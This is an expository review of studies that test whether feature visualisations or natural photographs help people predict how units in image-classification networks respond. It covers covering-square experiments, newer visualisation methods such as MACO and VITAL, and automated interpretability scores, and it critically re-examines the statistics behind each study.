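Two groups can have the same accuracy and still get different trials right. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of how often two people give the same answer, corrected for the matches that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

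A kappa of 1 means the two people always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% matches, for example, a pair who match on 66% of trials have a kappa of 0.32.

Average kappa, which measures how much people agreed with one another beyond chance, was 0.33 ± 0.05 among people with natural references. It was 0.14 ± 0.04 among people with synthetic references, the lowest of the five conditions. People with no references scored 0.28 ± 0.06, so they were evidently not guessing at random. They seem to have shared assumptions about which parts of a picture matter.

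People with natural and synthetic references were right equally often, but those who saw photographs agreed with one another more. Photographs must therefore have led people to the same mistakes more often, as well as to the same correct answers. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and so take more consistent information from them. Feature visualisations are more open to interpretation. Even with equal accuracy, this is a drawback for anyone who uses them in research, because two people who study the same visualisations may well make different predictions.

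The rule based on eye-catching regions matched people's choices best in every condition, with kappas between 0.27 and 0.40. Agreement was highest with natural references and lowest with synthetic ones, though the error ranges overlap. People apparently kept favouring eye-catching regions after seeing references. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a network trained to name objects may well depend on the regions that attract people's eyes.

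### Easy and hard units

Accuracy varied far more between units than between types of reference. People did very well on a few units in every condition, and were near the average on many. On one unit, from the pooling branch of mixed3b, their accuracy was clearly below 50%.

Zimmermann and colleagues show examples of easy and difficult units. One of the easiest, from the pooling branch of mixed5a, seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black. This combination is obvious in both the synthetic images and the photographs, and a participant can see at once which square hides it. For the difficult unit, in mixed3b, neither the reference images nor the query photograph makes it clear what the unit responds to. A score below 50% suggests that people found a plausible but wrong pattern there.

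Results also varied between photographs for the same unit, but only five people judged each photograph in each condition, so chance accounts for some of the variation.

The size of the effect that people had to predict matters too. The researchers measured it as the relative activation difference,

$$d = \frac{a_u\big(x^{(p^{+})}\big) - a_u\big(x^{(p^{-})}\big)}{a_u(x)}.$$

If a photograph gives an activation of 10, and the two copies give 9 and 3, then $d$ is 0.6. The values of $d$ varied widely, even though every photograph came from the very top of the ranking. Accuracy tended to rise with $d$, much more clearly for units from the pooling branches than for those from the 3 × 3 branches. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated. For the pooling branches it was 0.49 over all conditions, and for the 3 × 3 branches it was below 0.25 in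 every condition.

For the pooling units, the correlation was 0.43 without references, nearly as high as with synthetic ones (0.49). If people needed the visualisations to recognise large effects, the correlation should be weak without them. Trials with a large difference must therefore be easier partly because the important region stands out in the photograph.

### How large an advantage the study could have missed

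The scores for synthetic and natural references are equal to the nearest point, but both are estimates. Different people took part in each condition, so the errors are independent and combine in the usual way. The published ranges are two standard errors wide on each side, which makes the standard error 2 points for synthetic references and 1.5 for natural ones. For the difference between them it is

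$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

A rough 95% interval for the difference (synthetic minus natural) is therefore −5 to +5 percentage points. Rounding in the published figures could shift this interval by up to a point, and using the abstract's figure of 68% would give −4 to +6.

This rules out a ten-point advantage for feature visualisations, as well as anything like the 19-point deficit that the same researchers found online in the image-choice task. The data are compatible with an advantage or disadvantage of three or four points.

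Three or four points would be a small difference on a scale from 50 to 100. But natural references improved on no references by only seven points, so an extra four would make feature visualisations over 50% more useful than photographs. In the paper's abstract, Zimmermann and colleagues claim only that feature visualisations have no "substantial" advantage, but on their project page they say there is no "significant" one. The second statement correctly reports the test, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the two types of reference are equally good, which the study is too small to establish.

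A larger study could settle the question. The published errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points with synthetic references and 11 with natural ones. A study of the same design would need about 270 people in each condition, instead of 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Another option is to give each person more trials. With 18 answers each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, so much of the variation between participants is probably noise.

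The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of units. Every participant saw the same 18, and the published errors don't account for the possibility that other units would have favoured one type of reference. The size of this extra uncertainty is unknown. If the true difference between synthetic and natural references varied across units with a standard deviation of ten points, for example, the interval would widen to about ±7.

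Calculated the same way, the gain from feature visualisations over no references is 7 ± 5 points. That range runs from 2 to 12 points, so the study gives stronger evidence that they help than of how much they help. The experts' scores show the same seven-point gain, from 62% to 69%. The experts did four points worse with feature visualisations than with the other main type of reference. That difference is within the error, and it comes from only two people who had seen every photograph several times, so it can't settle which type is better. But it gives no sign of a hidden advantage for feature visualisations.

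### What a square can separate

The size of the square limits how well the task can separate a cause from whatever usually appears with it. The square is 40% as wide as the photograph and covers about 16% of its area. If a dog's face fills half the width of the picture, a square over the eyes also hides most of the muzzle and forehead. Someone who believes that the unit responds to the whole face will then choose the same copy as someone who knows that it responds to the eyes, and both will be right. The task can distinguish a dog's head from its legs, or the dog from the lawn, but often not the eye from the face, which was the example that motivated the task. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part that drives the activation.

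The two squares can also overlap, because the algorithm places each one independently. They may then differ only at the edges, which leaves a participant to compare two strips instead of two whole regions. The researchers allowed this because they wanted the largest possible difference in activation, and they don't report how often it happened.

Some patterns have no single location to cover. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the photograph evenly, covering a square removes about 16% of the response wherever the square lies, because the unit's activation is an average over all positions. The best and worst positions then differ only slightly, for reasons that have little to do with the texture, so knowing exactly what the unit responds to would hardly help people predict which is which. Units in the early layers are the most likely to respond to such patterns.

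A plain square adds four straight edges and a uniform interior to the picture, and a unit that responds to edges may respond to those. To find out whether the squares made the photographs too unnatural, the researchers compared the network's five most likely categories before and after covering. These agreed for 97.8% of the images, and the researchers concluded that the squares had only a marginal effect on the network as a whole. This is reassuring about the final output, but the experiment concerns single units, most of them many layers earlier. A unit in mixed3a could react strongly to the border of a square while the network still recognises a dog in the photograph. Comparing the unit's responses to squares of different colours, or with soft edges, would have been a more direct check.

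Covering part of an image can show that a region matters, but not which of its properties matters. If hiding a yellow and black object lowers the activation, the cause might be the colours, the stripes or the outline, and a participant can predict the drop without knowing which. Repainting the object blue would help separate these possibilities. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes the feature's activation instead of covering the photograph. It shows each example in two reconstructed versions, one with the activation reduced and one with it increased. Zimmermann and colleagues call for more complex interventions, and describe their task as the first quantitative test of this kind of understanding, not the only possible one.

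These limits apply equally to every type of reference, so they don't favour photographs, but they make any real difference harder to detect. Feature visualisations may well show fine distinctions that photographs can't, but noticing them would seldom help people with this task.

### The unknown ceiling

The study doesn't show whether 67% is a good score. It would be poor if a well-informed person could reach 95%, but good if nobody could exceed 75%. A perfect score is possible in principle, because the network itself provides the right answers, but no one knows how well a person would do with only a correct description of the unit.

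The experts' scores don't fill this gap, because they show how well two motivated people do with the same references, which may be incomplete or misleading. If all the references leave out something important, the experts will miss it too.

Some evidence suggests that the format isn't the problem. All participants with references had to get four practice trials in a row right before starting the main trials, and the catch trials used the same format. For both the practice and catch trials, the researchers had picked units and photographs that looked easy. People can evidently solve trials of this kind when a unit responds to something distinct and the photograph shows it in one place. Randomly chosen units often don't meet these conditions, and the best achievable score for them may be well below 100%.

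Researchers could estimate it by running the task with units whose behaviour they already understand from other methods, and giving participants a written description of each unit. A score of 90% would mean the problem lay with the references, while a score of 70% would mean it lay with the trials.

### References that point to the right place

Blurring all but the most important square of each reference photograph should remove much of the irrelevant content that proponents of feature visualisation object to in photographs, and the researchers expected it might improve performance. People scored 66% with the blurred photographs and 67% with the ordinary ones, and took about three seconds longer per answer when the photographs were blurred.

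Perhaps people can already see well enough what the nine photographs have in common. Their difficulty would then be finding that pattern in the query photograph, where the region containing it isn't marked, and sharper reference images wouldn't help with that.

The sharp square may also be too large to add much. It is the same size as the covering square, so it too may contain the whole face when only the eyes matter, and people who know where to look still have to work out which feature matters.

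The references also differ from the covering task in a subtler way. The sharp square marks a region that is enough to activate the unit when everything else is blurred, whereas participants in the covering task must judge which region the unit needs. If a photograph shows two dogs, either face may be enough on its own, so hiding one may not lower the activation much while the other is still visible. A reference can therefore show the right kind of content without indicating which covering square will lower the activation more.

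Finally, scores with all four types of reference may have been close to the highest that the task allowed. This would explain why such different references gave such similar scores, and it would mean that the experiment had little chance of finding an advantage for any of them. The experts' 73% with natural references suggests that there was some room above 67%, but not how much. Even so, marking the important region, which seems the most direct way to make photographs less ambiguous, did not produce the improvement one would expect from the argument for feature visualisations.

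### Using both kinds of image together

Few researchers look at feature visualisations alone. Olah and colleagues checked theirs against photographs, and Zimmermann and colleagues included the mixed condition because people commonly look at both. They thought the mix might combine the precision of synthetic images with the familiarity of photographs. Online participants scored 67% with it, the same as with either kind alone, and the experts scored 68%, their lowest score in any condition with reference images.

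This is the most relevant comparison for anyone who already has photographs and wonders whether to generate synthetic images as well. The rough interval for mixed minus natural references is ±4 points, so the study found no benefit but can't exclude a small one. The comparison is also slightly unfavourable to feature visualisations, because the total stayed at nine images and the four synthetic ones replaced four photographs. In practice, someone could use all nine photographs and the synthetic images too.

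A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to fur can test the idea by running photographs of fur without animals through the network. The participants had about seven seconds per trial and no way to test a hunch, so the experiment measured what people can read directly from the images. A feature visualisation might still be useful for suggesting an idea to test, even if it is no better than photographs for predicting the effect of covering part of an image with a square.

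## Repeating the covering test with a newer visualisation method

Participants in the original covering test saw images made with a method from 2017, so its weak result might reflect that method more than feature visualisation in general. Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a newer method, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* and tested it on people using a modified covering task. MACO helped people more than the older method did. No participants saw photographs as references, however, so the study can't show whether MACO images are better than natural examples.

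### Fixed magnitudes and free phases

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad to fine, at every orientation. Each pattern has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Together they form one complex number, $re^{i\varphi}$.

Olah and colleagues' method can change the magnitudes and the phases, and it boosts the broad patterns to reduce fine noise. Fel and colleagues argue that this boost stops working in very deep networks. They used the older method to visualise the 1,000 output categories of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. On average, the resulting images had much more energy in the fine patterns than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks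 such as VGG.

MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural images, such as ImageNet, and lets the algorithm change only the phases. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection, the target is

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a_u\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

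The finished image therefore can't contain more fine detail than an average photograph, even if the network would respond strongly to it. The algorithm has half as many numbers to adjust, needs no penalty term, and uses only two random transformations, added noise and a crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues chose to let the phases vary because research on human vision suggests that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

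The constraint prevents MACO from producing images with more fine detail than photographs usually have, though a unit that responds to dense, fine stripes may respond most to such an image. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative visualisation may sometimes need to depart from the natural spectrum. They also warn that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain anything, which is a good reason to test the method on people.

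MACO can also add a transparency mask with almost no extra computation. It records which parts of the image the gradient changed most during optimisation and fades out the rest.

### The human study

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to one of four conditions: the method of Olah and colleagues, MACO with the mask, MACO without it, or no references. In the first three conditions, the references for each trial were four visualisations in a 2 × 2 grid. Everyone judged units from ViT and two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50.

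All the units came from the output layer and stood for 19 object categories, including peacock, llama, cowboy boot, broccoli and three breeds of dog. Each person did six practice trials with feedback, then 57 main trials, one for each combination of category and network. No one saw the same photograph twice.

The analysis leaves out 17 people who scored significantly below chance (21 or fewer correct answers in 57 trials). Some of them may have misunderstood which copy they were meant to pick. But others may have been misled by the visualisations, and removing those people would make the visualisations look better than they are. Zimmermann and colleagues had avoided this problem because none of their exclusion rules depended on accuracy in the main trials.

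That left 174 people, or about 43 per condition. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same data, with the same four conditions and 174 participants, so it does not count as a second experiment.

### How much each method helped

Fel and colleagues show accuracy in each condition only in a chart. In the text, they report differences in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), estimated with a logistic mixed-effects regression. The regression accounts for some people being better at the task and some categories being easier. They corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons.

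| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no references | 0.92 | 2.5 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask, against no references | 0.69 | 2.0 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO without mask, against Olah and colleagues | 0.66 | 1.9 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask, against Olah and colleagues | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.005 |

If people without references were right 60% of the time, for example, these differences would correspond to accuracies of about 79% for MACO without the mask and 75% with it. The difference between the two was not significant, so there is no sign that the mask helps people with this task.

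Fel and colleagues also found no significant difference between the older method and no references, and they conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the older method does not. Their claim about the older method goes too far. Subtracting the figures in the table puts it 0.26 above no references. If its standard error is 0.13, like those of the other comparisons, a 95% interval with the same kind of correction runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, which includes both zero and a useful gain.

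In the original covering test, the older method raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, a difference of 0.30 in log-odds. The new estimate of 0.26 is almost the same. The two studies differ too much for the second to count as a replication, but it gives no reason to think the small benefit in the first was due to chance.

People did worse on ViT than on ResNet50 (by 0.49) or VGG16 (by 0.35), and the small difference between ResNet50 and VGG16 fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). These figures average over all four conditions, including the one without references, so they don't show whether the references helped less with ViT. ViT's trials may have been harder whatever people were shown.

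Fel and colleagues found no evidence that MACO's advantage depends on the network, although they designed it for deeper networks, where one might expect a larger advantage. They compared a regression that allowed the effect of the visualisations to differ between networks with a simpler one that did not, and kept the simpler one. The Akaike information criterion, the usual measure for such choices, was nearly the same for both, at 11,481 for the simpler model and 11,482 for the other, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between networks.

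### A different second square

As in the original study, one copy of each photograph had a square placed where it reduced the unit's activation most. Fel and colleagues found in a pilot study that the original rule for placing the square on the other copy made the task too easy, so they put it on an object of another category or on another part of the same object.

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
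|---|---|---|
| Networks | InceptionV1 | VGG16, ResNet50, ViT |
| Units | 18 inside the network | 19 output categories |
| Reference images per trial | 9 | 4 |
| Second square | where activation stays highest | another object, or another part of the same one |
| Trials per person | 18 | 57 |
| Photographs as references | yes | no |

The new placement improves the test in one respect. If one square covers a dog's muzzle and the other its back, participants can no longer find the answer with the rule "don't hide the object" and have to know which part of the dog matters. This comes closer to testing whether they can tell a cause from whatever accompanies it.

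However, many trials may not have required such knowledge. Suppose a photograph shows a llama beside a dog, with a square over each. A participant who recognises a llama in the visualisations will choose correctly without knowing which features of a llama activate the unit. The paper does not report how many trials were like this.

Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable. The difference between 75% in one and 67% in the other could come entirely from the position of the second square or the choice of units. Comparisons within each study are sound, and they show that MACO beats the older method for output units of these three networks. But they don't show that MACO would have done better in the original test, which used units with no category name and a network, InceptionV1, for which the older method makes fairly readable images.

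Output units are also unusual things to explain, because each already has a label. Someone who reads the word "broccoli" might do as well on these trials as someone who studies four synthetic images of it. A condition with only the category's name would have shown how much the images add.

### The missing comparison with photographs

Fel and colleagues know of the evidence that natural examples help people more than visualisations do, and suggest that this may be partly because the visualisations are unrealistic. They present MACO as a first step towards fixing this. A fifth condition with four photographs per trial would have been the obvious way to test their suggestion.

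Without a photograph condition, the study can rank visualisation methods but can't show that any of them beats real images. Photographs and the older visualisations gave the same accuracy in the original test, but MACO's advantage over the older method doesn't show that it would also beat photographs. The switch to output units might have improved accuracy with photographs just as much. Four photographs of peacocks would make the category obvious, and recognising the category may have been enough to answer many of these trials correctly.

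### Later methods

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran a smaller covering test with a method of the same name. The method starts with 50 real images. For a category, these are photographs of it; for a unit inside the network, they are the cropped pieces of photographs that activate the unit most. VITAL then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of the real images, rather than trying to maximise activation. For inner units, it gives more weight to the activations that contribute most to the unit's response, so background such as the grass behind a bird is less likely to appear.

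Forty-two people judged four output units and nine inner units of ResNet50. The percentages are consistent with each method receiving 42 answers for the output units and 126 for the inner units.

| Method | Output units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Olah and colleagues | 90% | 87% |

(DeepInversion is an earlier method that works only for output categories.)

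VITAL's lead over MACO on the inner units is eight answers out of 126. Görgün and colleagues report no significance test, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 13 percentage points. MACO's lead over the older method is two answers, far too few to confirm or contradict the larger study.

All these scores, even those for the older method, are much higher than the 67% in the original covering test. There was no condition without references, so we cannot tell how many trials were easy to guess. Görgün and colleagues cite both earlier studies as their protocol, but those studies placed the second square differently, which greatly affects the baseline. Görgün and colleagues also did not include photographs. This omission matters more for VITAL than for MACO because VITAL needs natural examples to make its images. Anyone who can use it already has the photographs, and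 needs to know whether the synthetic image adds anything to them.

In a separate study, 58 people rated visualisations from 1 to 5 and described some of them in their own words. They rated VITAL's images a better match to a category name than its rivals' images, and a better match than MACO's to photographs that activate an inner unit. The second result is unsurprising, since VITAL builds its images to resemble such photographs. The descriptions are better evidence, because people wrote them without seeing the category's name. Descriptions of VITAL's images were closest in meaning to the right name, as measured with a language model. This shows that people can recognise the object in the picture, but the study did not test whether they could predict what the network would do.

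Comparisons of this kind also depend on how well each team runs its rivals' methods. ResNet50 assigned only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made to the intended category. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other networks recognised 82% to 97% of their MACO images for a related ResNet. Differences in the networks and image sizes may explain the gap, but people in the two studies may have seen MACO images of quite different quality.

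*Feature Accentuation* (2024) does include a natural example, in a prediction task without covering squares. To explain why a unit responds to a particular photograph, its method starts from that photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. A penalty keeps responses in the network's early layers close to those for the original.

The experiment used 50 random units from InceptionV1's mixed4e module. For each unit, the researchers picked a cropped photograph that activated the unit strongly but was represented very differently in that layer from the unit's top natural example. Participants then chose between two other crops that were about equally similar to this photograph. One activated the unit strongly and the other not at all. About 98 people took part in each condition. They scored 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% with the top natural example and 58.4% with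 the accentuated image.

*Feature Accentuation* reports that the accentuated images gave better predictions on average (p = 0.021). The published standard errors are about 5 points per condition, twice the gap between the accentuated image and the natural example. They probably reflect variation between units, while the test compared participants. If so, the advantage may not carry over to other units. The study also favoured the new method, because it used pictures chosen as ones the natural example was likely to explain badly, and it showed participants one natural example, whereas earlier studies showed nine. Even so, people were wrong about two times in five.

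## Comparing nine networks, with people and with automated scoring

In the image-choice task, people predicted the responses of InceptionV1 better from natural examples than from feature visualisations. The same was true of other networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to test nine networks. People scored higher with natural examples in all seven networks for which the researchers made feature visualisations. The researchers also published more than 130,000 responses, which others have used to build programs that do the task in place of people.

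### The networks and their units

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people find a network's units easier to understand when the network is larger or was trained on more images. There were two reasons to expect that they would. Networks trained on more images classify pictures more like people do, perhaps because they rely on the same features. Larger networks also have more units, so they may have less need for units that each respond to several unrelated things.

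| Network | What distinguishes it | Correlation between a unit's natural and synthetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | smallest, with 6.8 million weights | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-201 | many more layers | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | the basis for three variants | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.27 |
| Clip ResNet-50 | first trained on 400 million images | 0.11 |
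| WideResNet-50 | more channels per layer | 0.46 |
| ViT-B | vision transformer | no synthetic references |
| Clip ViT-B | vision transformer, first trained on 400 million images | no synthetic references |
| ConvNeXt-B | largest, with 89 million weights | 0.31 |

For each network, the researchers drew 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the large late layers would not dominate the sample. For most of the convolutional networks, they drew from layers that included normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. For InceptionV1, they drew only from the last layers of each module, as in the earlier studies, so comparisons between InceptionV1 and the other networks are partly comparisons between different kinds of layer.

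The synthetic references needed more care because the settings Olah and colleagues had chosen for InceptionV1 did not work well on other networks, and the best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to choose the settings for each unit. It ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradients were no longer shrinking. It also searched for the largest weight on the diversity term at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. This avoids favouring one network, but the largest workable weight isn't necessarily the most helpful to people. Borowski and colleagues had blamed participants' mistakes partly on the diversity of the images.

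The two transformers have no synthetic references because the standard method produced incoherent images for them. A published adaptation produced clearer images, but only by adding so much noise that the search was effectively random.

### Who took part

Participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the trials followed the original format with the full set of references. The strongly activating query image came from the unit's top 200 among about 1.2 million training photographs, and the other came from those that activated the unit least. Each participant completed 40 main trials and five catch trials. For every combination of network and reference type, the researchers recruited until 63 people had passed the checks, which gave 30 answers for each unit. The 16 combinations yielded about 40,000 answers from the main trials.

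Only experienced workers in six English-speaking countries could take part, and they needed an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier jobs. The researchers then rejected anyone who

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials (the main text of the paper implies two);
- got fewer than four of the five catch trials right;
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions;
- took less than 135 seconds or more than 2,500 seconds overall;
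- chose the same position on the screen in more than 90% of trials;
- had already taken part.

These rules removed 57,310 of the 133,310 recorded responses, or 43%. About a fifth of the removed responses were excluded only because the person had taken part before. The scores therefore come from people who were attentive and could do easy trials.

The study had no condition without references, so its baseline is the 50% expected from guessing. That baseline is reasonable because people without references scored close to 50% in the original experiment, but nobody checked it for the new networks.

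### Natural examples in seven networks

Zimmermann and colleagues show each network's exact score only in a chart, but they write that all nine scored about 80% with natural references. Scores with synthetic references were lower for every network tested with them.

Robust ResNet-50 was the network most likely to have helpful feature visualisations, because its training makes it less sensitive to the adversarial patterns that can fill optimised images with noise. People scored significantly higher with its synthetic references than with those of any other network except InceptionV1, but they still did much better with its photographs.

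Confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones in almost every network when people saw natural references, but in two networks at most when they saw synthetic ones. Another drawback of feature visualisations, then, is that people apparently can't rely on their sense of certainty to tell which conclusions to trust.

The last column of the table shows the correlation between units' scores with photographs and their scores with synthetic images. The correlations are weak to moderate, partly because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of a unit's score. Some units may still be easier to understand from synthetic images, as a few were in the original experiment.

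Testing several hundred randomly chosen units across nine networks gives much better evidence than testing a single network could. The advantage of natural examples is now much less likely to be an accident of InceptionV1 or of the 45 units in the first experiment. Why natural examples did better is still unclear, because they still resembled the query images more closely than the synthetic ones did. The study also used only the older visualisation method, so it provides no evidence about MACO or VITAL.

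### Larger networks and larger datasets

Neither a network's size nor its training data made a clear difference to its score. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than InceptionV1, but most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately did not score higher with natural references and tended to score lower with synthetic ones. Networks whose decisions more closely resembled people's did not score higher either.

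Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice. In a pilot, the standard deviation of scores across units was about 15 points. With that spread and 84 units per network, the 95% interval for the difference between two networks is roughly ±4.5 points. The study could easily have missed a gap of three or four points, but probably not one of ten. On the study's project page, the researchers say that InceptionV1 "is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models", which is a stronger claim than these tests support.

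The comparisons don't isolate the effect of size very well. ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in its whole design as well as its number of weights. The Clip networks learned from 400 million images, but by matching them with captions, so the training task changed along with the dataset. The results show that these newer networks are not easier to understand unit by unit, but the effect of size alone is less certain.

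A more recent experiment with a different task supports the same conclusion. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, asked people to predict where in a new image a feature would activate. Features from networks trained on labelled images were consistently easier to predict than those from self-supervised models, which learn from large collections without category labels, and foundation models, which serve many purposes.

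### Less extreme photographs

Borowski and colleagues had warned that their scores might not hold for less extreme query images. The new study tested this with ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50. It kept the same reference images but took the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the matching low percentiles.

A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection does, though about 12,000 photographs activate it more. Even this change sharply reduced scores with natural references, and the scores fell further at each harder level. With synthetic references, the researchers tested only one harder level, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The paper's text gives that level as the 99th percentile, but the chart's legend gives it as the 95th. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level, but the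 pattern was similar for those 63.

The units that people had found easiest did not reliably stay easy. A unit's most extreme photographs are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour across the rest of the collection, and feature visualisations were even worse.

The harder trials seem fair even if a unit responds to one thing at its extreme and to another at moderate levels. Someone who wants to understand the unit needs to know about both, so references that show only one are incomplete whatever the shape of the activation distribution. Zimmermann and colleagues instead defend the trials by arguing that the activations have a single smooth peak, with no separate group of images at the top. They show this for 15 units of InceptionV1, not for the two networks in the harder trials. A single peak also doesn't rule out mixed content, because the activations for two kinds of photograph can overlap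 enough to leave no visible gap.

### A first automated measure

Testing 767 units with people cost about 12,000 US dollars, and a modern network can have tens of thousands of units. The researchers therefore released their data, called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, and invited others to predict people's scores automatically. Their own two attempts failed because units were no easier for people when they responded at one clear spot in the image instead of across a wider area, or when they responded rarely instead of often.

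Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried a simpler idea. If a unit responds to one recognisable thing, its top photographs should look alike. Their interpretability index takes the unit's top $M = 5$ photographs $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and adds up the similarity of every pair:

$$II(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k).$$

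The similarity usually comes from LPIPS, a measure that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. The index has an arbitrary scale, so its values are useful only for comparing units.

To check LPIPS against people, Klindt and colleagues had a program use it to do the image-choice task. The program compared each query image with the nine strongly activating references and chose the query most similar to any one of them. They measured how well it predicted people's choices using the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The highest score was 0.71, in the early layers of ResNet-50, and scores were lower in later layers. They call LPIPS a "good first proxy", which is the most these scores support.

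They used the index mainly to look for feature directions, which are weighted combinations of units, found by an algorithm, that may each represent one kind of content. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images, directions found by clustering scored higher than single units. The researchers left out feature visualisations because people had consistently done worse with them.

### Replacing the participant

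In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the whole trial, including the weakly activating references. They call the result the machine interpretability score. It relies on DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a long list of numbers, and the similarity $f$ of two images is the cosine similarity of their lists.

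Each trial has two query images, $q^+$ and $q^-$, of which $q^+$ activates the unit strongly. It also has nine strongly activating references, $E^+$, and nine weakly activating ones, $E^-$. The program first averages the similarity of a query image $q$ to each set:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e).$$

It then calculates how much more the query resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones:

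$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

The right choice is easy if $\Delta$ is much larger for $q^+$ than for $q^-$. The program converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly,

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different photographs. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.16. The researchers chose it with 5% of the units that people had judged, so that the scores would cover about the same range as people's. (The published formula multiplies by $\alpha$ instead of dividing. With cosine similarities, that version could never give a score above about 0.66, whereas the paper reports scores of 0.99.)

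Suppose a unit's strongly activating references show dogs and its weakly activating ones show bridges. In one trial, $q^+$ is a photograph of a dog, with an average similarity of 0.50 to the dogs and 0.25 to the bridges, so $\Delta(q^+) = 0.25$. The other query, $q^-$, shows a road and has average similarities of 0.22 and 0.31, so $\Delta(q^-) = -0.09$. The difference is 0.34, and dividing it by 0.16 gives 2.125, so $p$ is 0.89.

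In a second trial the dog is small and half hidden behind a fence. The similarities are 0.30 and 0.28 for this photograph and 0.26 and 0.30 for the other query. The difference is only 0.06, which gives $p = 0.59$. Over these two trials the unit would score 0.74.

### Agreement with people

The score for a single unit correlates at 0.80 with the proportion of people who answered correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate by simulation that the correlation can't exceed about 0.82, because 30 answers give only a noisy estimate of how hard a unit is. With the older similarity measures LPIPS and DISTS in place of DreamSim, the correlations are only 0.50 and 0.70.

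For whole networks the correlation is 0.98, which is less impressive than it looks. The human data cover 14 combinations of network and difficulty. All nine networks scored about 80% on easy trials, so much of the spread probably comes from harder trials. A measure could reach a high correlation by distinguishing hard trials from easy ones, even if it ranked the nine networks less well.

The researchers also used the scores to predict how well people would do on units of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet judged. In each network, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The average score was 0.99 for the high group in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. Then 236 people did the image-choice task with these units. People did best on the high group, worse on randomly drawn units and worst on the low group, with accuracies close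 to the predicted values.

Across the new units, the automated score correlated with people's accuracy at 0.85. Picking units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so 0.85 shouldn't count as an improvement on 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues call the experiment causal because they selected units by their score, but they didn't change the units themselves. The result is best understood as a successful prediction about new data, which is still stronger evidence than a fit to old answers.

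### Seventy million units

The researchers automatically scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using natural references. They estimate that the same work with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 highest. This time the ranking covered nearly all of InceptionV1's layers, so its good result in the human study was probably not just due to which layers the researchers had sampled. The best units scored about equally well in every network. The networks differed mainly in their worst units, and some had a distinct group of units with scores only slightly above 0.5.

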